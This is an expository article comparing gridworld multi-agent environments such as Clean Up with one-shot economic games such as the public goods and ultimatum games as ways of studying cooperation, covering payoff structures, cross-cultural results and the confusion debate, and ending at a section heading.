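# Spatial multi-agent environments and one-shot economic games as tests of cooperation

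## What are the two kinds of test, and how do they differ?

Researchers study cooperation with two kinds of experiment, spatial multi-agent environments and one-shot economic games. In an economic game, each player makes a few explicit choices, and a rule that everyone knows turns the joint choices into payoffs, usually money. In a spatial environment, players move around a simulated world, see part of it, and change it as they go, but they have no explicit option to cooperate. Most of the environments in this literature are gridworlds, which are flat maps of square cells. Both people and computer programs can play either kind of test.

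Both kinds of test usually present a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates but individuals have a reason not to. Economic games came first, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from them. Interest in spatial environments comes partly from fieldwork. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), a review of experimental methods, points out that the rules in long-lasting fisheries mainly concern where, when and how to fish, rather than how much. A game in which players choose only an amount can't include such rules.

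### Two economic games

The best-known economic game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. Four letters name the possible payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give these values:

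| Payoff to you | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

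A game whose payoffs fit in a table like this is a matrix game, and different payoffs create different dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can defect out of greed (T is more than R) or fear (P is more than S). In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and exploiting a cooperator gives 3, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will.

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to groups and lets players cooperate by degrees. Each of *n* players starts with *e* tokens and puts some number *c* of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *M* and shares it equally, whoever contributed. Player *k* therefore earns

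$$u_k = e - c_k + \frac{M}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give the traditional parameters of a public goods game as four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player's share is 24. The free rider also keeps the original 20 and finishes with 44. If only one player contributes everything, the pot of 20 grows to 32 and each share is 8. The contributor finishes with 8, the lowest of these payoffs, while the other three finish with 28.

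A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, whatever the others do, while the other three players gain 1.2 between them. This conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever the multiplier is between 1 and *n*, the number of players. Below 1, contributing would reduce the group's total, and above *n*, a contributor would get back more than they put in. Arithmetic is the only skill players need, and once they have done it, they know everything about the situation except what the others will choose.

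### Clean Up, step by step

Clean Up is a gridworld version of the same problem, and many studies have used it. In the version that Hughes and colleagues (2025) describe, five players share a map of 23 by 16 cells with an orchard in one area and a river in another. A game, or episode, lasts 1,000 time steps when computer programs play. Each apple a program collects is worth one point.

At each step, a player sees only the part of the map around its own figure. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the programs had a window of 15 by 15 cells. The human players in the 2025 study had a window of 27 by 27 cells and could have seen the whole map from the middle, but part of the map was out of view in 94.3% of steps.

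The player then picks one elementary action. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on language models in such games, lists nine: step forward, backward, left or right; turn left or right; stand still; fire a beam that penalises another player; and fire a cleaning beam. Only the cleaning beam directly affects the public good, and it works only when the player is near the river and facing some dirt.

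Meanwhile the river gets dirtier. At each step a new unit of pollution appears with probability 0.5, until pollution covers 32% of the river. The dirt slows the orchard down. If $F_t$ is the polluted fraction at time *t*, the chance that an apple grows back is

$$p_t = p_{\max}\cdot\frac{H_{\text{depletion}} - F_t}{H_{\text{depletion}} - H_{\text{abundance}}}$$

where $H_{\text{depletion}}$ is the pollution level at which growth stops and $H_{\text{abundance}}$ the level at or below which growth is as fast as it can be. In the version for programs these are 0.32 and 0, and $p_{\max}$ is 0.03. A spotless river gives a 3% chance, a river 16% polluted gives 1.5%, and at 32% the orchard is dead. Since a new unit of dirt arrives about every second step, cleaning once settles nothing. Somebody has to keep going back.

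Cleaning carries no fee, but it takes time. The cleaning beam has a short range, so a player has to leave the orchard, walk to the river, aim, clean, and walk back while the others eat. A player who stays in the orchard benefits from the clean river and loses nothing. If all five stay, the river fills up and there is nothing left to eat. This is the structure of the public goods game, where a player lost 0.6 of a token by contributing. Here the rules don't fix the loss, which depends on how many apples are ripe, how far away the river is, and how well the player aims.

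The benefit of cooperating is also harder to state in spatial environments. In the linear game, every token contributed adds the same benefit, so counting tokens shows how much a player helped. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of spatial environments, describes a seven-player Clean Up in which apples grow at the best rate when two players clean at once, so an additional cleaner may give up apples for little benefit to the group. In one test scenario, four altruistic programs do all the cleaning, and three visitors help the group most by staying in the orchard and eating. An observer who counted cleaning actions would call those visitors free riders.

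"Clean Up" has several versions, which differ in ways that could affect behaviour. The map measures 25 by 18 cells in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020). In *Melting Pot 2.0*, each player sees an 11-by-11 window, with nine rows ahead and one behind. Punishment also varies. When one player fires at another in the 2018 version, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, whereas in *Melting Pot 2.0* the target leaves the game for 50 steps. Players in the plain public goods game can't punish each other, so comparing it with Clean Up may partly be comparing games with and without punishment.

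### Commons Harvest

Players cooperate in Commons Harvest by holding back, rather than by doing something as in Clean Up. Apples grow in patches, and a picked apple grows back only if others remain nearby. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast reimplementation of many of these environments, sets the chance of regrowth per step at 0.025 when at least three apples remain within a radius of two cells, 0.005 when two remain, 0.001 when one remains, and zero when none do, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. On average, an apple with three neighbours takes 40 steps to return and an apple with one neighbour takes 1,000, the length of a whole episode in the 2018 version of the game.

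Each player gains by taking the next apple, but the group gains if players leave enough unpicked. Social scientists call this a common-pool or commons problem, as opposed to a public goods problem. The difference matters for measurement because restraint can't be observed directly. A program that picks few apples may be sparing the patch, or it may be bad at finding apples.

### Markov games, policies and players

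Both environments are modeled as Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states (where everyone stands, which apples are ripe, how dirty the river is), a list of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state once all have acted, and a reward for each player. If players see only part of the state, the model also needs a rule for what each of them sees. Leibo and colleagues note that a matrix game is a Markov game with a single state that everybody sees in full.

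In a matrix game, a single action can be called cooperative, but in a Markov game with many states the term applies to a policy, a rule that maps what a player observes to what it does next. "Walk to the nearest apple and never clean" is an uncooperative policy, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* includes as a short piece of code. An action such as turning left counts as cooperative or uncooperative only as part of a policy. Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma when its cooperative and defecting policies earn payoffs that satisfy the conditions for a dilemma, though this definition needs some care to apply.

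Two kinds of program play these games. One is the learning agent, which acquires its policy by reinforcement learning, or trial and error on rewards. In the 2025 study, each agent was a neural network that took in the pixels of its local view and output a probability for every action. It started with no built-in information about apples or rivers and trained for 100 million steps, the equivalent of 100,000 episodes. It was trained to maximise its future reward, with each step of delay reducing a reward's weight by 1%, so an apple 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an apple now. This discounting discourages cleaning, whose benefits arrive late and go mostly to others.

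A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a description of the situation and replies with an action. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) presents a variant of Clean Up entirely in words. The prompt states that a clean river helps everyone and that apples go to whoever reaches them first, and the model replies with a mode such as "clean" or "harvest", a goal with a target cell, and a brief reason. Such an agent starts with information that a learning agent has to pick up through experience, although in this variant it still has to find out by experiment which tools remove which kind of waste. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the model instead reads the rules and writes a program that plays the game. The program can look up the position of every apple on the map, so it isn't limited to a local window, one of the features that set Clean Up apart from a matrix game. Results depend on the information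 each player starts with, even when the environment has the same name.

### One-shot, repeated, network and spatial

The words "spatial" and "repeated" both cause confusion here. Spatial and repeated settings differ in what players can do to one another.

Players play a one-shot game only once with a given partner or group. The game is one-shot because nobody can reward or punish an earlier choice, so someone can play twenty in an afternoon, provided the partner changes each time and learns nothing of the player's past.

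In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before. This changes their incentives even though the payoff table stays the same. A player who defects today may lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow, so even a purely selfish player can have a reason to cooperate. Repetition also lets players take turns exploiting each other, so Leibo and colleagues require a matrix-game dilemma to satisfy 2R > T + S. With the payoffs above, two players who alternate would average 2 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

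A spatial environment, as the term is used here, needs movement and a landscape that the players' actions alter. Network games therefore don't count, although researchers often describe them as having "spatial structure". In a network game, players hold fixed positions on a lattice or network and play a matrix game with their neighbours. Who is next to whom can matter a great deal, but each player only chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They don't move or use up resources, and the choice takes no skill to carry out.

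Clean Up is more like a repeated game than a one-shot game. The same five players share the map for a whole episode, see some of what the others do, and can respond by helping to clean, giving up on cleaning, or firing a beam. In the 2025 experiment, human groups stayed together for 14 episodes, so they interacted repeatedly across episodes as well as within them. This gave people time to build reputations, and they cleaned more when they could tell one another apart. If players cooperate more in Clean Up than in a one-shot public goods game, repetition is therefore the first explanation to consider, before the spatial setting.

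### The differences side by side

Leibo and colleagues list five features of real dilemmas that matrix games leave out. Real dilemmas extend over time; cooperation is a property of policies; it comes in degrees; players can see what others are starting to do before they commit themselves; and everyone acts on partial information. The list is a fair guide to what a gridworld adds, though it is a little hard on economic games as a whole. The public goods game already has degrees of cooperation, and repeated games already extend over time. Against the one-shot game the contrast is much sharper:

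| | One-shot economic game | Gridworld such as Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | One | About 1,000 per episode, each a small movement or use of a tool |
| Timing | All choose before seeing any other choice | Players watch one another and adjust as they go |
| Information | Full knowledge of the payoffs | A local view; players may have to learn how the world works |
| Skill required | Understanding the payoff rule | Finding the way, aiming, and being in the right place in time |
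| Repetition | None with the same partner | Continuous contact with the same players |
| Room for communication | None, unless the experimenter adds a channel | Position, waiting, gestures and visible work all carry signals |
| Can one compute an equilibrium? | Yes, often by hand | Not by standard analysis; researchers rely on simulation |

Of the differences in the table, Hertz and colleagues emphasize timing most. If everyone in Clean Up eats until the apples run out and then walks to the river together, the outcome is equal but wasteful. Staggered shifts, with some players cleaning while others eat, keep the outcome equal and are more productive. Hertz and colleagues argue that a matrix game cannot represent this because its players all move at the same time. Their claim is true of one-shot games, which have no second round, but too strong for repeated games, in which players can and do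 alternate from round to round. Even repeated games, though, cannot represent the finer detail of a shift change, such as a player seeing another leave the river and setting off to replace them.

Spatial environments make it hard to separate a player's skill from their motive. In the public goods game, a player who contributes nothing has chosen to do so or, at worst, misunderstood the rules. In Clean Up, a player who removes little dirt may be selfish, slow, or lost. Human participants in the 2025 experiment went through six tutorials before the first episode, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

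The two kinds of test differ in how researchers find the equilibrium. In a one-shot game, an experimenter can work out from the payoff table what a self-interested player should do, then measure how far people depart from it. Hertz and colleagues call gridworlds of this kind intractable for standard game theory, by which they mean the classical tools for two players and two actions. Hughes and colleagues (2018) report that it is not feasible even to work out analytically which policies cooperate and which defect. Researchers therefore have to use simulation to set the benchmark for self-interested play, and anything the simulated players fail to learn will be missing from that benchmark.

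A one-shot game and Clean Up differ in every row of the table. If the same people contribute half their tokens in the one-shot game but hardly ever clean in Clean Up, the difference might come from the repeated contact, the partial view, the difficulty of aiming, or not being told how much they give up by contributing. We can't tell which from the two results alone.

These differences do not always occur together. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses a two-player game called CleanUp-lite, which shrinks the river and the orchard to one column of cells each. It keeps the movement and the pollution but lets both players see everything.

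*SocialJax* has an environment that combines a partial view of the map with a payoff table. Four players roam the map collecting green "cooperate" tokens and red "defect" tokens. When one player zaps another, the program pays both from a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 1, weighted by the proportion of each colour they are carrying. A player with three green tokens and one red who meets a player with only red ones loses half a point, and the other gains 4. The experimenter sets the payoffs for every encounter in advance, as in any matrix game, but the players still have to find the tokens and each other.

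## What does a one-shot economic game measure?

In Clean Up, it is hard to tell a selfish player from one who doesn't know what to do. A one-shot public goods game removes most of that difficulty, so a contribution of zero looks like good evidence of what the player wants. The case for economic games depends largely on inferring motives from choices in this way. Researchers have used this inference to compare people in very different societies, but they disagree about how far to trust it.

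### The case for economic games

The experiments that came before these games help explain their appeal. Social psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s often tried to make laboratory experiments resemble real life. Hertz and colleagues cite Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which several actors gave an obviously wrong answer in front of one real participant, and Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an actor pretended to suffer electric shocks. Such experiments made a lasting impression, but they were hard to repeat. Actors could influence participants in ways that nobody noticed, and a whole staged session might yield a single data point. Laboratories also measured outcomes differently, which made their results hard to pool.

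A payoff table avoids most of this trouble. Two laboratories that use the same table give players the same problem, and both can compare behaviour with the same benchmark of self-interested play.

The experimenter can also change one payoff and leave the others alone. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) had people play eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and systematically varied what each player stood to gain or lose. Clean Up has no single setting that determines how much a player gives up by cooperating.

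Playing only once removes the selfish reasons for cooperating that come with repeated contact. Anonymity also removes the concern for reputation, since nobody can tell others who was generous. Both work only if players believe what the experimenter tells them.

### The same game in fifteen societies

The best demonstration of what a portable protocol can do began with an odd result in 1996. The Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, bargained much less generously than students anywhere. Twelve field researchers then took the same games to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describe the results.

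The main experiment was the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, provisionally receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept anything above zero, so a proposer who expects this would offer the smallest amount possible. But university students most often offer half, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time.

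The team ran the game with 564 pairs. The players were anonymous to one another, played once, and bargained over at least a day's wages. The researchers first tested everyone's understanding and excluded people who didn't seem to grasp the rules. These are some of the results in the 2005 paper:

| Society | Average offer | Rejections, all offers | Rejections, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
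| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | No such offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |

Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% across the societies, whereas earlier comparisons of students in different countries had found little variation. Responders behaved as the theory of self-interest predicts in about half of the societies, but there was no society where proposers commonly made the tiny offers it predicts.

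The team ranked each society on how much making a living depended on cooperation and how much people relied on markets. In the 2001 analysis, the two rankings together explained 68% of the variation in average offers, while a player's sex, age and relative wealth had no significant relation to their offers. The Machiguenga, who work mainly within the family, ranked near the bottom for cooperation. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, ranked at the top and made the highest offers. The 68% figure deserves some caution because it rests on fewer than twenty groups and on rankings the researchers made themselves.

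The protocol also varied a little between field sites. The researcher in Lamalera used cigarettes instead of money so that the game wouldn't look like gambling, and showed responders offers he had made up. Stakes ranged from one day's wages to about ten days' wages. Still, the procedure was much easier to repeat across sites than a gridworld would have been. Clean Up would have needed screens and hours of practice at every site, and familiarity with video games would have varied along with culture.

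The project's best-controlled comparison is a public goods game that the same experimenters ran with the same protocol among the Machiguenga and at the University of Michigan. Players could withdraw money from a group fund, and whatever they left grew and was split equally among all players. The 64 students left 43% on average, and the 21 Machiguenga left 22%. About a quarter of the students left everything, but none of the Machiguenga did.

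Groups with similar averages can also behave differently. Students in these games usually split into people who give everything and people who give nothing. The Tsimane gave 54% on average, well within the students' usual range, but very few of them gave everything or nothing.

### How games separate motives

A generous offer in the ultimatum game could come from a wish to be fair or from fear that the responder will refuse. The dictator game separates the two motives by removing the responder's right to refuse. Henrich and colleagues report that students offer 40% to 45% on average in the ultimatum game but usually 20% to 30% in the dictator game, where the most common offer is nothing. The games are otherwise the same, so the gap suggests that fear of refusal accounts for a good part of the ultimatum offer.

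Something still has to explain the 20% to 30%. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal payoffs, and that they mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Suppose player *i* receives $x_i$ and the other player receives $x_j$. The value of the outcome to player *i* is then

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta_i\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

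Here $\alpha_i$ is how much the player minds each point they are behind, and $\beta_i$ is how much they mind each point they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $0 \le \beta_i < 1$ and $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$. If both are zero, the player cares only about their own payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. For a player with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the mutual outcomes are still worth 3 and 1 because both players get the same amount. Exploiting a cooperator puts the player 4 points ahead and is worth 4 − (0.5 × 4) = 2. Cooperating with a defector puts the player 4 points behind and is worth 0 − (0.5 × 4) = −2.

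| Value to you | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | −2 |
| You defect | 2 | 1 |

The best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate. This holds whenever 3 is greater than 4 − 4β, that is, when β is above one quarter. The best reply to a defector is still to defect, however large α is. Two such players are therefore in a Stag Hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, even though the monetary payoffs are the same, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

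The player's choice now depends on what they expect the other player to do. If they think the other will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 5*p* − 2 on average and defecting is worth *p* + 1, so they cooperate only when *p* is above 0.75. A player who hates inequality this much but puts the chance of cooperation at 70% will defect, and the experimenter can't tell that choice from a selfish player's.

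Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, dealt with this problem by taking expectations out of the public goods game. They used a variant of the strategy method. Each participant filled in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. Everyone also made one ordinary contribution. A random draw then picked one group member, whose table determined what they gave, based on the ordinary contributions of the other three. Any row could affect how much money participants received, so they had a reason to take every row seriously.

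The pattern of answers helps distinguish motives. A selfish player writes zero in every row. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* explains that theories of plain altruism, or of pleasure in giving, predict the same contribution whatever the others do. Fischbacher and his co-authors found that about a third of their participants were free riders, who gave nothing in any row, and half were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more.

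The inequity-aversion formula can produce this pattern. With the payoffs used earlier, contributing a token to the pot costs the giver 0.6 and narrows their lead over each of the others by 1. If the other three have all given the same amount, a player with β above 0.6 matches that amount and gives no more, while a player with a lower β gives nothing. On this account, conditional cooperators pay to keep payoffs fair, even among strangers they will never deal with again.

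### Do people understand the game?

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West tested that account by replacing the other players with computers. A computer has no use for money, so nobody can contribute out of concern for its welfare. If conditional cooperation came from fairness, it should have disappeared, but participants divided into the same types as they do with people. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income also tended to cooperate more. In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), the university's account of the research, Burton-Chellew argues that many supposed conditional cooperators believe that generosity will make them money.

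In a Stag Hunt, and in many real situations, the most profitable choice depends on what others do. A participant might understandably but wrongly believe the same of the linear public goods game, where each contributed token loses the contributor 0.6 whatever others do. That participant might fill in the table just as a fair-minded person would.

A much larger experiment, reported in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), supports this reading. In Lausanne, 845 participants filled in the table twice, once for a group of people and once for a group of computers. The instructions explained that the computers would contribute at random, and participants had to click on the words "I understand that I am in a group with the computer only."

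| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants did what the fairness account requires: cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers. The formula also predicts that participants will exactly match the others' contributions when the others all give the same amount, but only 10% did so with people and 8% with computers. The form's design also had an effect. Of 64 people whose boxes were all prefilled with the maximum contribution, only one changed them all to zero for the computers.

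Several economists have defended the older view. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) let participants play only after they had answered control questions correctly. The researchers then asked how much a player should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had given 30 units. The correct answer is nothing, and only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other got it wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences drive contributions to people, and suggest that contributions to computers may come from social norms.

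Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that, in the same data, 74% of participants in the second study gave the wrong answer when asked whether the income-maximising contribution depends on what the others contribute, the question that Burton-Chellew and his co-authors had used. A person can know that zero is best once the others have given 30 and still think that their own contribution will encourage the others to give. Strømland and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which about 40% of 2,042 participants got a question similar to Wang's wrong even after a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, point out that Wang's team had no comparison group with fewer control questions, so the team can't show that its longer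 quiz reduced the confusion.

In the experiment most favourable to the fairness account, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*) told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's, and told others nothing. If confusion were increasing cooperation, the explanation should have made people cooperate less. It had no significant effect on conditional contributions, ordinary contributions or beliefs. This is a more direct test than a comprehension quiz because the experimenters assigned the information. It could still have missed a modest effect, and some participants may have read the explanation without taking it in.

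People's reports that they understand a game are weak evidence that they do. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported not fully understanding the task. Yet contributions did not rise when the experimenters made each contributed token more valuable to the group, although Henrich and colleagues cite earlier work in which contributions rose. People who ignore the return might be following a norm of giving a decent share, or they might not understand what the return means.

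Evidence from games with many rounds is also mixed. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* finds that contributions fall fastest when players can see their own earnings, which is what we would expect if players were learning how to earn more. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) find that simple learning can't produce the decline that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. Players in a one-shot game have no earlier rounds to learn from, so any initial confusion affects the result.

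A good objection to the computer experiments is that they assume participants misread the payoffs but understood that their partners were machines. People might also cooperate with a computer out of a habit formed with other people. The 2022 paper accepts this possibility but argues that if people apply habits from daily life to computers, where those habits don't fit, they may also do so in an anonymous game with strangers, and then their choices don't reveal a considered preference there either.

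If everything participants gave to the computers was a mistake, concern for others explains about 4 of the 34 percentage points they gave to people. If the computers instead triggered a real cooperative habit, concern for others could explain all 34. Neither the raw contribution nor the conditional table can show which estimate is closer to the truth, so a one-shot game needs a control condition before it can reveal much about motives.

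### The name of the game

Even people who understand the payoffs may disagree about what kind of situation they are in. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested this in *The Name of the Game* (2004), using a prisoner's dilemma with the same rules and payoffs for everyone but called the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others. About a third of the American students playing the Wall Street Game cooperated on the first move, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. Acquaintances had picked out some of the students as likely cooperators and others as likely defectors, but these reputations did not predict who cooperated. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and predictions about them from their instructors, gave a similar result.

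These experiments ran for several rounds, so players' later moves could be responses to earlier ones. The first move is closest to a one-shot choice, although a player who expects more rounds already has some reason to start by cooperating. That reason was the same under both names, so it can't explain the gap between them.

The name may have changed what players wanted, or only what they expected. The inequality-averse player in the worked example cooperates only if they think the chance that the other player will cooperate is above 75%. If a friendly name raised their estimate from 70% to 80%, they would switch from defecting to cooperating, even though their preferences had not changed.

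When the Orma of Kenya played the public goods game, they quickly gave it their own name, the *harambee* game, after the local custom of collecting voluntary contributions for schools and roads. They gave 58% on average. In the ultimatum game, the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it. Rejecting a high offer loses money, but a large unsolicited gift there puts the receiver under an obligation and in a lower position. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people faced with an unfamiliar task ask themselves, "What familiar situation is this game like?" and behave accordingly.

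If they are right, players in different societies saw the same protocol as different situations. The comparison can still help show how daily life shapes cooperation, which is what the researchers wanted to learn, but it is harder to read an offer as a measure of how much somebody values fairness in general. An Orma player's 58% may show how people behave at a *harambee*, and the same player might give much less in a game that reminded them of a market.

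### Small worlds and large worlds

A better-designed game might reduce confusion and framing effects, but Hertz and colleagues object to the matrix itself because it treats cooperation as one discrete act. In life, people walk forward, say hello and open a door, and often no single moment in the sequence separates cooperation from defection.

They add that game theory biases descriptions of social life toward players who reason about one another's reasoning. People who share a physical space can coordinate by easier methods, such as seeing what someone is looking at, noticing what is within that person's reach, or using a landmark to decide where to meet. A table of payoffs includes none of this, so researchers who build an experiment on one will tend either to explain coordination by strategic thought or to leave it unexplained.

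Hertz and colleagues borrow a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage, who illustrated it in 1954 with two proverbs. In a small world, you know what might happen and can plan for it, so you can always "look before you leap". A large world has possibilities you can't foresee, so you have to explore and sometimes "cross that bridge when you come to it". A researcher who models a fishery as a matrix game assumes that it is a small world. If the people who fish there can't list their options and the consequences in advance, the matrix leaves out the problem of discovering them, which takes up most of their time.

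An economist can reply that models are meant to leave things out. Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that a model with all the variety of the real world would be as useless as a map on a scale of one to one. The dictator game removes the recipient's power to refuse but keeps the rest of the ultimatum game, so we can learn something about fear of refusal by comparing the two. If the games also had a landscape, a limited view and many small movements, a drop in generosity would have too many possible causes.

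This is a good answer when the missing feature has little to do with the question. A study of whether people will give up money to avoid being ahead of a stranger doesn't need to include the walk to the river. The answer is weaker when the missing feature may decide the outcome. A group might agree that everyone should clean and still fail, because nobody notices the dirt in time or because two people set off to clean while a third assumes it's their turn. In the matrix version, where each player only chooses "clean" or "eat", that group would count as fully cooperative.

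## Can a spatial environment be reduced to a payoff matrix?

To turn Clean Up into a matrix game with the choices "clean" and "eat", a researcher has to specify how many apples each combination of choices yields, and the rules of Clean Up don't give those numbers. Leibo and colleagues proposed measuring them by simulation, and researchers now use versions of this method to check whether a gridworld contains a social dilemma. But Leibo and colleagues argued that the resulting matrix leaves out how hard each kind of behaviour is to learn, which can affect whether players cooperate.

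### How to estimate the matrix

They tested the method on Gathering, a gridworld for two players. Each apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed number of steps after someone picks it. Players can fire a beam in a straight line, and a player who takes two hits leaves the map for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

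The method has five steps:

1. Train learning agents under different conditions. In Gathering, the researchers varied how quickly apples reappear and how long a hit player stays away.
2. Pick a measure of behaviour and use it to sort the trained policies into cooperators and defectors. In Gathering, the measure is how often an agent fires while both players are on the map, so peaceful agents are cooperators and aggressive ones are defectors.
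3. Play the policies against each other in every pairing: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each.
4. Average the rewards for each pairing over many episodes. The averages give R, P, S and T.
5. Check whether these averages satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma.

The conditions are the same as for any matrix game: R must exceed both P and S, 2R must exceed T + S, and either T must exceed R (greed) or P must exceed S (fear). Leibo and colleagues call the table of averages an empirical payoff matrix.

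The formal definition of a sequential social dilemma has three parts: a Markov game, a set of cooperative policies, and a separate set of defecting policies. From at least one starting state, these must produce a payoff matrix that meets the conditions for a social dilemma. So we can't say whether Gathering is a sequential social dilemma until we specify which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting.

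Aggression comes in degrees, so the definition can have two thresholds, with policies that fall between them counting as neither cooperative nor defecting. In the experiments, the researchers sorted policies by the conditions they were trained in. Cooperators came from versions of Gathering with plentiful apples and short absences, where agents learned to fire less, and defectors came from versions with scarce apples and long absences.

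The definition also has to say what counts as a payoff. It uses the expected discounted reward,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is player *i*'s reward at step *t* and γ is the weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay, again 0.99. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode therefore carry about 63% of the total weight, so a policy that gives up apples early for a bigger harvest later can look good to a researcher who counts apples and bad to the agent that has to learn it.

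### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two cooperators in some version of Gathering collect 300 apples each, and two defectors collect 180 each. When a defector is paired with a cooperator, the defector collects 360 and the cooperator 120.

| Apples to you (invented) | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 300 | S = 120 |
| You defect | T = 360 | P = 180 |

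R is greater than both P and S, and 2R is 600, compared with 480 for T + S. Defecting gains 60 apples against either a cooperator or a defector, so both greed and fear are present and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

If T falls to 280, perhaps because apples reappear so quickly that removing a rival barely makes up for the time spent aiming, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Greed no longer gives a reason to defect, since attacking a cooperator earns 20 fewer apples than cooperating with one, but fear still does. A player who is more than 75% sure that the other will cooperate should now cooperate too, whereas in the first version defecting was better whatever the player expected.

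A change in one cell can therefore change the kind of dilemma, which makes sampling error a serious problem. Suppose that each average in the original table has a standard error of 40 apples. If the errors are independent, the standard error of T − R is

$$\sqrt{40^2 + 40^2} \approx 57$$

and the 95% interval around the estimated difference of 60 runs from about −51 to 171. The researcher can't tell whether defecting against a cooperator pays, and so can't tell a prisoner's dilemma from a Stag Hunt. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would take about three and a half times as much data. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating games by simulation, points out that limited samples can also produce spurious equilibria, which exist in the estimated game but not in the true one.

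Running more episodes reduces only part of the error. If a researcher trains one cooperator and one defector and plays them against each other a thousand times, the averages will be precise but will describe only those two programs. Another training run might produce an agent that aims better or harvests more slowly. Leibo and colleagues repeatedly drew policies at random from each set until the averages settled, so their estimates include some of the variation between trained agents.

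### What the method found in Gathering and Wolfpack

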